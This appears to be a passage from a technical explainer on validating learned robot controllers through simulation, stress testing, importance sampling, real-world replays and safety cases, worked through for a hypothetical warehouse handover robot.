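Only the remaining cases need sampling. Suppose workers move towards the arm in one handover out of ten. The company then has to show a violation rate below 1% among those handovers, which takes 299 trials without a violation instead of 2,995. In all 299, the worker must move towards the arm, perhaps staged with a dummy on a moving cart, since 300 ordinary handovers would include only about 30 such cases. The company also has to estimate the share of these handovers correctly, because if it is actually two out of ten, 598 trials are needed.

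### Testing a new policy on the old policy's data

All of this applies to one policy, so if the company retrains it every month, each version needs its own evidence. During the trials, workers would face a policy that nobody has tested on people. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes a method, Dejavu, that avoids this exposure by testing the new policy using only real runs of the policy already in use.

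The method works when policies choose their actions with some randomness. At each step of a recorded run, engineers divide the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded action by the probability that the old policy would take it. They multiply these ratios together to get a weight, ρ, which is high for runs that the new policy would produce more often. Each run then gets a weighted cost:

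X = Σ γᵗ × min(ρₜ, ρ_max) × cₜ

Here cₜ is the cost at step t (for example, 1 for a violation), ρₜ is the weight up to that step, γ discounts later costs, and ρ_max caps the weight. The average of X estimates the new policy's real-world cost. A betting argument like Chen and Weng's turns this estimate into an upper bound, which engineers can check as data arrive. Dejavu deploys the new policy only if this bound, plus an allowance for costs after the end of the recording, is within the limit.

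The simulator trains the new policy but supplies none of the evidence. If it is poor, the new policy is more likely to fail the test or to need more data, but the chance of wrongly passing an unsafe policy stays within the stated limit. To cover an endless series of updates, Dejavu divides its allowed error probability into shares of a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on, which add up to one. In the experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%, provided four assumptions held:

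- The cost at each step has a known maximum.
- The weight never exceeds the cap.
- Nobody trains or chooses the new policy using real data or test results from the current one.
- The first policy is safe, either by design or according to its own real trials.

The second assumption is hard to meet. The experimenters capped the weight at about 2.7. A two-second handover has about 100 steps, and the weight reaches 2.7 by the last one if the new policy is 1% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action. Dejavu therefore suits small changes to a policy. It doesn't suit a network that always gives the same output for the same sensor readings, so the warehouse arm would have to vary its movements slightly at random while working next to people. The third assumption seems to rule out tuning the simulator on the recordings the company will use for the test.

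Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that steers around hazards, and a small grid world with icy tiles. A second simulator stood in for reality, and the training simulator was deliberately too optimistic. Over 20 repeats of each task, Dejavu did not exceed its promised error rate and earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. A method that learned directly in the second simulator earned the most reward, but it often deployed policies that broke the cost limit.

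These results are encouraging, but the guarantee didn't strictly apply to them because the second assumption didn't hold. If it had, 100% of the total weight would have remained after capping, but Tangri and Calliess measured averages of 80%, 92% and 98%. Capping lowers the estimated cost, so the error makes a controller look safer than it is.

Dejavu also needs a lot of data. In the running task it used about 9,600 runs of 1,000 steps each. For the warehouse, suppose the new policy's true rate is 0.2 violations per 1,000 handovers, the limit is 1 per 1,000, and each handover counts as at most one violation. Tangri and Calliess's formula gives an average of at least 20,000 handovers for a single test at 95% confidence. These would come from the robot's normal work, with no extra risk, but at 500 a day they would take 40 days, too long for a company that retrains every month. The first policy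 still has to be safe before this can begin, which for the company means either 2,995 real handovers without a violation or a physical limit.

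## Searching for rare failures in simulation

All but 20 of the warehouse company's 100,000 simulated handovers were harmless. Engineers can learn more from the same computing time by steering the simulator towards dangerous conditions. They do this to find failures that they can study and fix, and to estimate how often failures will occur. People often confuse these two purposes. A search that finds 500 violations in 10,000 runs serves the first purpose well, but it doesn't show that the robot fails 5% of the time, because the search was designed to favour dangerous conditions.

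### Falsification and adaptive stress testing

Falsification starts with a list of disturbances that the search program may vary. For a handover, these might include the moment the worker grabs the box, the strength of the pull, and the error in the camera's estimate of the box's position. The program also needs a score for each run, since a plain pass or fail gives no hint of where to look next. Corso and colleagues describe scores, or costs, that drop below a threshold exactly when the system fails. The company could use

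cost = 140 newtons − peak contact force

The program tries some disturbances at random, then concentrates on variations of those with the lowest scores. A score below zero means a violation. The program outputs a counterexample, a complete record of the disturbances in one failed run, which engineers can replay.

The counterexample may be absurd, such as a worker who yanks the box back and forth ten times a second. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. In the version that *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) presents, engineers use reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a second program that picks the disturbance at every time step. Its reward for a run is roughly

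reward = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − penalty

where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so likelier sequences earn more. The penalty applies only to runs that end without a failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), it is the miss distance, or how far the run stayed from failure, which guides the adversary before it has found any failure at all.

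The probability term can lead the search to failures that an engineer wouldn't think of. Suppose the strength of a tug and the camera error are independent and both follow bell curves. A tug four standard deviations above average causes a violation even with a perfect camera. A tug of two standard deviations combined with a camera error of two standard deviations also causes one, and is about 55 times as likely.

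*Adaptive Stress Testing* applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision. The ACAS X developers received these findings, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. A variant of the method compared ACAS X with the older system it was meant to replace. The warehouse company could make the same kind of comparison after each retraining by searching for handovers in which the new policy hits a worker too hard and the old one doesn't.

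"Most likely failure" means the most likely one that the search found. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), an adversary based on a neural network found likelier failures than an older search method did. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that searches also tend to settle on a single failure. Engineers who fix that one may have several others left.

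### Why an empty search is weak evidence

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested learned controllers for a four-legged robot. In simulation, they gave a simple walking policy four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons in each direction, and the robot never fell in 1,000 trials. An adversary trained with the same force limit, which could observe the robot's movements and time its pushes, made the robot fall every time.

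Both results can be right, because random pushes may topple this robot less than 0.3% of the time while a badly timed series topples it reliably. Whether the second result matters depends on how often such a series occurs in real use, which the experiment didn't estimate.

The outcome also depended on what the adversary could vary. Shi and colleagues attacked a much tougher policy, which had walked a robot through caves and tunnels in a robotics competition. The adversary couldn't make the robot fall by controlling only the speed commands, only the error in the robot's sense of its own tilt, or only small forces on its feet, but it could by controlling any two of these together. A company that ran only the three separate searches would have missed these failures.

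A search with a poorly chosen objective can also miss failures. When Shi and colleagues rewarded an adversary only for lowering the walking policy's reward, the adversary made the robot walk badly but not fall. Only three of 100 human volunteers with a background in robotics toppled the simple policy when given five minutes each.

Sometimes a failure happens in simulation and the scoring program misses it. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the hand-written rules that score simulated robot tasks, describes a rule that reports success when the robot lifts a bottle 3 centimetres, even if it never shakes the bottle as the task requires. If the warehouse scoring program measured the force between arm and worker but not between box and worker, no search could find a case where the corner of a box hits a worker's face.

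### Estimating a rate with importance sampling

To estimate a rate, engineers need to undo the bias they introduced by favouring dangerous conditions. Let p(x) be the probability of condition x in the warehouse, q(x) the probability with which the engineers simulate it, and fail(x) the chance that it leads to a violation. Multiplying and dividing by q changes nothing:

violation rate = Σ p(x) × fail(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × fail(x)

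The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q, with each violation multiplied by the weight p(x) / q(x). This method, called importance sampling, gives the correct answer on average as long as q gives some probability to every condition that can cause a violation.

Suppose workers tug at the box in 2% of handovers, a tug leads to a violation 1% of the time, and nothing else ever does. The true rate in the simulator is then 0.2 per 1,000, and 10,000 ordinary runs would contain about two violations, too few for a useful estimate. The engineers instead include a tug in half of the 10,000 runs. They see about 50 violations, each with a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, so the estimate is

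50 × 0.04 / 10,000 = 0.2 per 1,000

The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 250,000 runs to do as well.

Raising the share of runs with a tug further, to 99%, would make the estimate unreliable if handovers without a tug can also cause violations. Usually, none of the 100 runs without a tug would produce a violation, and the estimate would look stable but be too low. If one did, it would have a weight of 0.98 / 0.01 = 98 and add 9.8 per 1,000 to the estimate.

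*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a common safeguard called the defensive mixture. If engineers draw a tenth of the runs from the ordinary mix of conditions, q is never less than a tenth of p, so no weight can exceed 10. Bounded weights don't guarantee a good estimate, though, because the estimate also depends on how well engineers have searched for the regions where failures occur. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) treat finding these regions as a separate first step, and warn that even an estimator with finite variance may be unstable with a limited number of runs. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports more instability when failures lie in several separate regions.

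In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to test a learned policy for a four-legged robot. They trained a network to predict which bumps and dips in the simulated ground would make the robot fail, such as by falling or getting stuck, and then simulated those more often. The estimated failure rate was about 3.6 in 10,000, so 120,000 ordinary runs would have produced about 43 failures, compared with at least 681 in the weighted runs.

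Another test used a real robot arm that picked up a banana. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72% after further training, but the weights were so uneven that the 50 trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones.

### Errors that more runs cannot remove

The weights are only as accurate as p. In the warehouse, the 2% for tugging came from a supervisor. If the real figure is 10%, the violation rate is 1 per 1,000 and the robot misses its target, but the estimate will still settle on 0.2 per 1,000 however many runs the company adds. The figure of 3.6 in 10,000 for the walking robot studied by He and colleagues has a similar problem. It assumes that every listed combination of bump size and position is equally common, which is unlikely to be true of any real floor. The researchers note that a finite pool of test conditions need not match the conditions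 of real use.

Errors in the simulated physics also bias the estimated violation rate. In the earlier example, a simulator that underestimated force by 10 newtons gave a rate of 0.2 per 1,000 handovers when the true rate was 1.1. This error can compound an error in how often tugs occur. If all of those violations involve tugs, a tug leads to a violation 5.5% of the time. If tugs then occur in 10% of handovers, the true rate is 5.5 per 1,000, more than 27 times the estimate.

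The company can investigate the effect of a wrong p by changing the weights and recalculating, without running the simulator again. It would find that its estimate meets the target as long as tugs make up less than 10% of handovers. However, reweighting cannot correct errors in the simulator's physics.

### Simulated failures on real machines

Several teams have tested simulated failures on real machines. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used a self-driving car and a pedestrian dummy on a test track. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues flew a drone, though its mission software was hand-written rather than learned. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Goel, Wang and colleagues searched for small changes to an object's shape that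 make learned policies for robot arms fail, then 3D-printed the altered objects. Shi and colleagues replayed an attack on their real walking robot.

| Study | Simulated failures tried | Result on the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | 2 unsafe encounters with a pedestrian | 5 of 8 runs unsafe, including a collision |
| Chambers and colleagues | 6 software faults | 4 recurred |
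| Goel and colleagues | 4 altered shapes | All 4 cut the success rate sharply |
| Shi and colleagues | 1 attack using false tilt readings and speed commands | The robot lost its balance, as in simulation |

These shares aren't comparable, because they count different things (runs, faults and shapes), and all the samples are tiny. Still, they suggest that a simulated failure is worth replaying. Goel and colleagues' simulator also came close to the real success rates. A learned policy that inserted the original plug in 90% of real trials inserted the two altered plugs in 22.5% and 55%, compared with 25% and 45% in simulation. Shi and colleagues' simulator matched the real threshold for falling. The robot stayed up in both simulation and reality when the tilt error was at most 2 degrees, and at 3 degrees it fell in simulation and began to fall in reality. On a flat indoor floor, the robot's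 own tilt estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees.

None of this shows how many real failures a search misses. Fremont and colleagues provide a little evidence, because they also replayed five tests that had been safe or nearly safe in simulation, and one of the 15 runs was unsafe. If the runs were independent, the true share of unsafe runs could be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. In the unsafe run, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 1.94 metres of each other, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The simulated distance was larger than in one of the tests the team had classed as robustly safe.

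Some failures are too dangerous to replay in full. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a learned controller for stunts such as the J-turn, in which a failed attempt can roll the car over. The experimenters used simulation to pick the least risky places to test. The real car peaked at 5.6 metres per second, compared with 12.8 in simulation, so it had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy. The trials still exposed an error in the simulation, where the car's body barely rolled under sharp sideways forces, probably because the suspension was too stiff. The trials couldn't show whether the real car would stay upright at full speed.

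Rerunning a failure in a second simulator takes less effort and can filter out false failures. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as genuine only if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This removes many failures caused by quirks of a single physics engine, but the rule is risky for a safety case. If only one simulator models crushed cardboard, a real failure caused by crushing would appear only there, and the company would discard it.

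### What an assessor should ask for

Besides the number of runs, the search budget should give an assessor the list of disturbances and their limits, the scoring rule, the search method, how often the engineers restarted it from different starting points, and the results of every search, including abandoned ones. It also helps to know whether the search can find a failure known to exist. Chambers and colleagues tested their search on an 18-month-old copy of the drone software. The search found the one fault of the relevant kind that the developers had since discovered in that code, and seven that they had not.

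For coverage, Corso and colleagues describe a measure that lays a grid over the possible disturbances:

coverage = 1 − average of min(dⱼ, δ) / δ

Here dⱼ is the distance from grid point j to the nearest simulated run, and δ is the grid spacing. The measure equals 1 when there is a run at every grid point. With ten values for each of six disturbances, the grid has a million points, so 100,000 runs can test at most a tenth of them. The measure also leaves out any disturbance that isn't on the list. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists when to stop testing among the field's unsolved problems, so the company should at least set its stopping rule in advance.

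Any claim about a rate needs a source for each assumed probability. Counting tugs in the 300 real handovers would be better than asking the supervisor. Six tugs would give a rate of 2%, with an upper limit of about 4% at 95% confidence, well below the 10% at which the estimate reaches the target. This result would apply only to workers as experienced as those who took part.

Finally, the assessor should choose a sample of simulated violations and near misses, and engineers should replay each one several times on the real robot with a dummy. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, the same test ended in a collision in one run and a gap of over 6 metres in another. If a failure recurs in five out of eight replays, a single replay will look safe 38% of the time, but three replays will all look safe only about 5% of the time. As with the paired trials, the sample should also include some handovers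 that looked safe in simulation.

When a failure doesn't recur, the company should find out why before dismissing it. Both drone faults that didn't recur involved the geofence, a virtual boundary the drone must not cross, and Chambers and colleagues concluded that the simulator modelled it poorly. Any simulated flight that passed because of the geofence is therefore also in doubt.

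## Writing the safety argument and keeping it valid

The person who approves a robot needs to see doubts about the simulator next to the results they affect, so engineers record both in the safety case. For a simulated test, the case includes a claim, the operating domain in which the claim should hold, an argument that the simulator is credible for that claim, the results, and what could still be wrong.

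Ryan, Fletcher and Imai (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, call simulation one of the most important means of assurance for machine learning in control systems, but say its use is uncertain in many respects. Three published methods help engineers base a safety argument on simulation.

### What the published methods require

The University of York publishes two complementary methods, SACE for a whole autonomous system and AMLAS for a component built by machine learning. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the top claim into two parts, that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains so outside it. The warehouse robot might be outside that context when a lamp fails or a visitor reaches for a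 box. The company has to show that the robot detects the change and does something safe, such as putting the box down on a shelf.

To support a claim with tests, engineers have to show that the system passed, that the tests were sufficient for the operating context, that the team ran them rigorously, and that the test platform represents the real system. If the tests are simulated, they must also justify that the models are valid enough for the claim. The argument needs all of these statements to be true. If an assessor is 90% sure of each of the first four, and they are independent, the assessor can be only about 66% sure of all four together. Another 100,000 runs would not make the assessor any surer that the test platform represents the real system.

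*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) also calls for tests with real hardware where simulation is weak, for instance on friction that changes with wear. It warns that navigation results from Gazebo, a common robot simulator, can be very different from those of a real robot, and that simulators often neglect sensor noise such as reflections. It doesn't explain how to show that a simulator is representative, but a company can use one of the credibility frameworks from medicine, aerospace or nuclear engineering to do this.

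Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt AMLAS to learned controllers. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed data set, so they treat the simulator as the source of its data and judge it as AMLAS judges data:

- **Accuracy:** the simulator reproduces the real dynamics.
- **Completeness:** it covers the operating environment.
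- **Relevance:** its sensor inputs match those on the deployed robot.
- **Balance:** training takes the policy through a suitable mix of situations.

Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in risky zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it succeeded 60.2% of the time, collided in 7.56% of missions and spent an average of 15.94 steps in the zones, so it passed. A separate team, whose plan the developers hadn't seen, then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in the zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the project went back to an earlier stage.

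The separate test was worth running, but the developers had passed the policy too easily. An average of 15.94 steps doesn't show that every mission stays below 20, and 602 successes in 1,000 trials could have come from a policy with a true success rate of about 57%. The example also assumes that the simulator models the vehicle perfectly. Imrie and colleagues leave trials on a physical robot to future work.

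UL 4600 is a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, so it doesn't bind a warehouse. UL (2023), which publishes the standard, lists imprecise, inaccurate or incomplete simulation models among the things a safety case must address. But UL also says that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable risk levels. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the creator of the safety case is responsible for defining "safe". The warehouse company could therefore follow UL 4600 and still not know whether 1 violation in 1,000 handovers is acceptable.

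### Published safety cases

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case, though for a learned pedestrian detector rather than a controller. The detector triggers the emergency brake of a simulated car. Even with a deliberately minimal operating domain, the case includes 34 pieces of evidence. The car began to brake in all 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, but it still hit the pedestrian in two that started only 15 and 20 metres away.

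To stop the car from braking for harmless objects, the team added a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. It rejected all the cones, spheres and other basic shapes that stood in for harmless objects. On the images reserved for independent verification, it raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. There had been almost no increase on the developers' own test images. The 3.2% was still below the limit of 7%, but about nine in ten of the additional misses were adult men. Real streets contain dogs and bin bags as well as cones, and Borg and colleagues warn that simulated training data particularly limit the validity of the negative examples.

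Imrie and colleagues describe a 2024 safety case for a learned controller on the Quanser QCar, a small, physical research vehicle. The safety case covers only three stages of AMLAS, and they applied those stages after the controller existed. By then, evidence about how the simulator or the training scenarios were chosen can be hard to recover.

### The warehouse company's case

Suppose the previous policy caused 60 violations and the current one caused 20 in the same 100,000 simulated handovers. The company has also replayed 60 of those handovers on the robot with a dummy, using both policies. It chose the 30 with the highest simulated forces under each policy, because taking all 60 from the previous policy's worst would have favoured the current one. On average, the current policy's peak force was 11 newtons lower in simulation and 9 newtons lower on the robot.

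| Claim | Evidence | Stated doubts | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current policy is gentler than the previous one in the listed conditions | 20 simulated violations against 60; lower forces in the 60 replays | A dummy doesn't tug or grab early | Yes |
| The tests covered all 60 combinations of box weight, handover height and light level | More than 1,600 simulated runs of each; force-plate tests of boxes; real images from every aisle | The team measured damp boxes only at low speed | Yes, for dry boxes |
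| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 handovers is a violation across the operating domain | 20 violations in 100,000 simulated handovers; none in 300 real ones | The simulator may read up to 32 newtons low; the frequency of tugging is a guess; only 12 workers took part | No |

The coverage claim means only that the company tested the policy under those conditions with a simulator that represents them, not that the robot is safe in them.

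The people who approve the robot need to know how often it will hit workers. The company could make the last claim true by rewording it as "the robot met its target in simulation", but the reworded claim would not give them that rate.

### Two repairs

The company could narrow the claim until real trials can support it. In the B. John Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences' *Proceedings of the 4th International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023), experts suggest restricting a system's operation when complete assurance isn't achievable. The company might restrict the robot to one aisle, dry boxes, trained workers and an arm speed of at most 0.3 metres per second. All 2,995 real handovers without a violation would then take place under those conditions.

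Under UL 4600, a company that excludes a condition from the operating domain has to argue that the exclusion doesn't create an unacceptable risk. UL gives the example of a vehicle that isn't meant to drive in snow. Unforecast snow can fall during a journey, so the safety case has to show that the vehicle can stop safely and that such stops will be rare enough.

Suppose that untrained workers in the warehouse try to take the box in 5% of handovers and that a badge reader fails to detect them one time in ten. Then 0.5% of handovers fall outside the operating domain. If 10% of those are violations, they add 0.5 violations per 1,000 handovers, half of what the target allows. The company would have to show a rate below about 0.5 per 1,000 for the remaining handovers, which takes 5,990 real handovers without a violation. It should also check what happens to the damp boxes the robot refuses, since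 workers may injure their backs lifting them.

UL 4600 doesn't cover how effective human supervisors are, so it won't help the company show that a colleague at the stop button can keep these trials safe.

The other repair is to add an independent force-limiting function, so that safety no longer depends mainly on the policy. Under the AMLAS guidance, the wider system must stay acceptably safe even when the learned component produces wrong outputs that engineers have predicted. Imrie and colleagues suggest overriding such outputs with a predefined safe action. For the warehouse arm, a conventional safety controller would cap the speed and make it retreat when the force rises too far.

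With such a controller, even weak evidence about the policy becomes useful. After an allowance for the small number of workers, the 300 real handovers limit the violation rate of the policy alone to about 3.3%. If the safety controller fails to prevent at most 1 in 100 of those violations, the combined rate is at most

0.033 × 0.01 = 0.00033, or 0.33 per 1,000

The company can show a failure rate below 1 in 100 by running 299 staged tests in which the controller never fails. Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, so the combined result holds with at least 90% confidence.

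However, the 1 in 100 figure has to hold in the situations where the policy goes wrong, so the staged tests must include a dummy that moves towards the arm.

The company also has to prove that the limits are low enough. At 0.3 metres per second, the peak force of about 120 newtons is acceptable at the chest but almost twice the limit for the face. To protect the face, the company would have to slow the arm to about 0.16 metres per second or make the contact softer. Engineers would still need to measure the pressure at the corners of the box.

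Finally, the safety controller needs sensors and a computer that don't fail together with the policy's, and its response must not create a new hazard, such as dropping a box on someone's foot. It must also trip rarely enough that nobody switches it off. A protective function can introduce errors of its own, as the second network in the pedestrian detector did. With this repair, simulation mainly helps engineers choose which contacts to measure.

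### What to repeat after a change

According to *Assured Autonomy* (2020), an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context and doesn't hold permanently. Under AMLAS, engineers repeat the deployment process for every update of the learned component. They can reuse evidence that the update doesn't affect but must explain why it's still valid.

| Change | Evidence that usually still holds | Checks to repeat |
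|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Code checks; measurements of boxes and motors within the tested range | All simulated scenarios and failure searches; the comparison of speeds and grips with the validated range; paired trials; the real trials behind any claimed rate |
| New gripper | Code checks; light levels in the aisles | Mass, stiffness and grip measurements; force-plate tests; camera tests with the new gripper in view; tests of the safety controller; everything listed for retraining if the policy changes too |
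| Simulator update | All real measurements and trials | Problems with exact answers; time-step study; comparison with the stored measurements; every simulated result the safety case uses |
| New site | Contact and motor measurements, if the boxes and speeds are the same | Images from the new aisles; a sample of boxes; workers' behaviour; the list of scenarios; a supervised pilot |

The two repairs differ most when the company retrains the policy. With a restricted deployment, the measured violation rate applies only to the policy that was tested, so each retrained policy would need another 2,995 trials. At 500 handovers a day, that is six days of supervised work per retraining, or six days a month if the company retrains monthly. Most of the evidence for the force-limiting function would remain valid, because it depends on the arm's speed, mass and hardware. The company would still have to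 check whether the new policy creates situations that the staged tests left out.

A new gripper can undermine both repairs. If it raises the moving mass from 8 to 10 kilograms, the peak force at 0.3 metres per second rises from about 120 to 134 newtons, and the margin below the chest limit shrinks from 20 newtons to 6. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, lists revalidation after changes to the robot's body as a research need.

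The company shouldn't update the simulator and retrain the policy at the same time. If simulated violations then fell from 20 to 8, nobody could tell whether the robot had become safer or the new simulator simply produced fewer violations for the same policy. Running the old policy in the new simulator first separates the two effects.

At a new site, the hard part is noticing what has changed. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) says that changes in a system's operating context make it harder to reuse parts of a safety case. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that the case should explain where its assumptions about the context came from and why the list of them is complete. If the warehouse company has done this, it can use the list as a checklist for the next building. In a cold store, for instance, someone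 working through the list would know to ask about damp cardboard and workers in thick gloves.

### Updating the case with field data

SACE covers only the work before deployment, so the company needs a separate plan for the period after it. The AMLAS guidance requires engineers to monitor the key assumptions during operation and to prepare a response if one fails. In one of its examples, a self-driving car hands control back to a human driver when the light drops below the level its pedestrian detector needs.

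For the warehouse, the company could give each important assumption a number to track. Workers are expected to tug at the box in about 2% of handovers, and the simulated violation rate reaches the target at 10%. A rise to 5% should therefore start a review. The company could track the share of contacts above 0.4 metres per second, the share of forces above 112 newtons and the camera's position error in the same way. It should also record workers' reports and presses of the stop button, because the arm's sensors may miss a contact.

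Field data can also settle the claim that the simulation couldn't support. In 30 days at 500 handovers a day, the robot would complete 15,000. If three were violations, the company could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.5 per 1,000. That result would apply to one policy at one site, and workers would have borne the risk while the company collected the data. Monitoring therefore doesn't justify deploying a robot before its safety case is adequate.

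The company should set a rule in advance for pausing the robot. Suppose it investigates every violation and stops the robot after three in a working week of 2,500 handovers. At a true rate of 0.2 violations per 1,000 handovers, the rule would stop the robot by chance in about one week out of 70. If the rate rose to 2 per 1,000, the rule would stop the robot in the first week about 88% of the time.

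Engineers should then recreate each field violation in the simulator. If the violation doesn't occur there, the simulator has missed a real failure, and they have to reconsider every claim that depends on the simulator. Imrie and colleagues recommend recording sequences of states for learned controllers, since the cause may occur several steps before the visible error. *ACCESS* (2024) discusses evaluating the safety case itself on data from the running system. This could reveal a broken assumption within minutes, but only if engineers had written it down with a measurable limit.

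### Can a long file mislead an assessor?

By now the warehouse company's file might run to hundreds of pages of code checks, force-plate recordings, grades and simulated runs. The main criticism of such files is that an assessor may mistake their length and organization for proof of safety. This file would be mostly accurate, but it would not include data on how often a new employee tugs at a box.

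This has happened with conventional machines. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years, but the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

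Independent review is the usual answer, but its value depends on what the reviewer does. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who may work for the same company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The technical assessment draws on expertise within the development team. An auditor could therefore find a source for every number in the warehouse file, including the supervisor's guess about tugging, without checking whether the guess was sound. The separate team's 250 trials with the delivery vehicle suggest that an assessor with the skill and authority to run new tests would be a much stronger safeguard.

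Supporters of safety cases can fairly reply that simply following a standard hides more of the reasoning. Adler and Klaes point out that when a company does this, the argument that the standard's requirements lead to a complete set of assumptions stays implicit. A safety case at least gives critics something specific to challenge. The experts at the 2023 workshop also want companies to state the uncertainty of their claims and evidence, in numbers where possible, and suggest including outside experts as independent moderators.

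The company can encourage such criticism by asking someone to write the opposite case, that the robot causes 5 violations per 1,000 handovers. That person would point to the 12 experienced workers, the guess about tugging and the possible 32-newton error. A robot with that violation rate would have about a 22% chance of matching the company's clean real-world record, against about 94% for one with the simulator's rate. The record is therefore only about four times as likely with the better robot, which is poor support for a claim about injuries.

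Critics can challenge only the weaknesses they think of, so an outside assessor still needs to run random checks on the real robot with workers the company didn't select.
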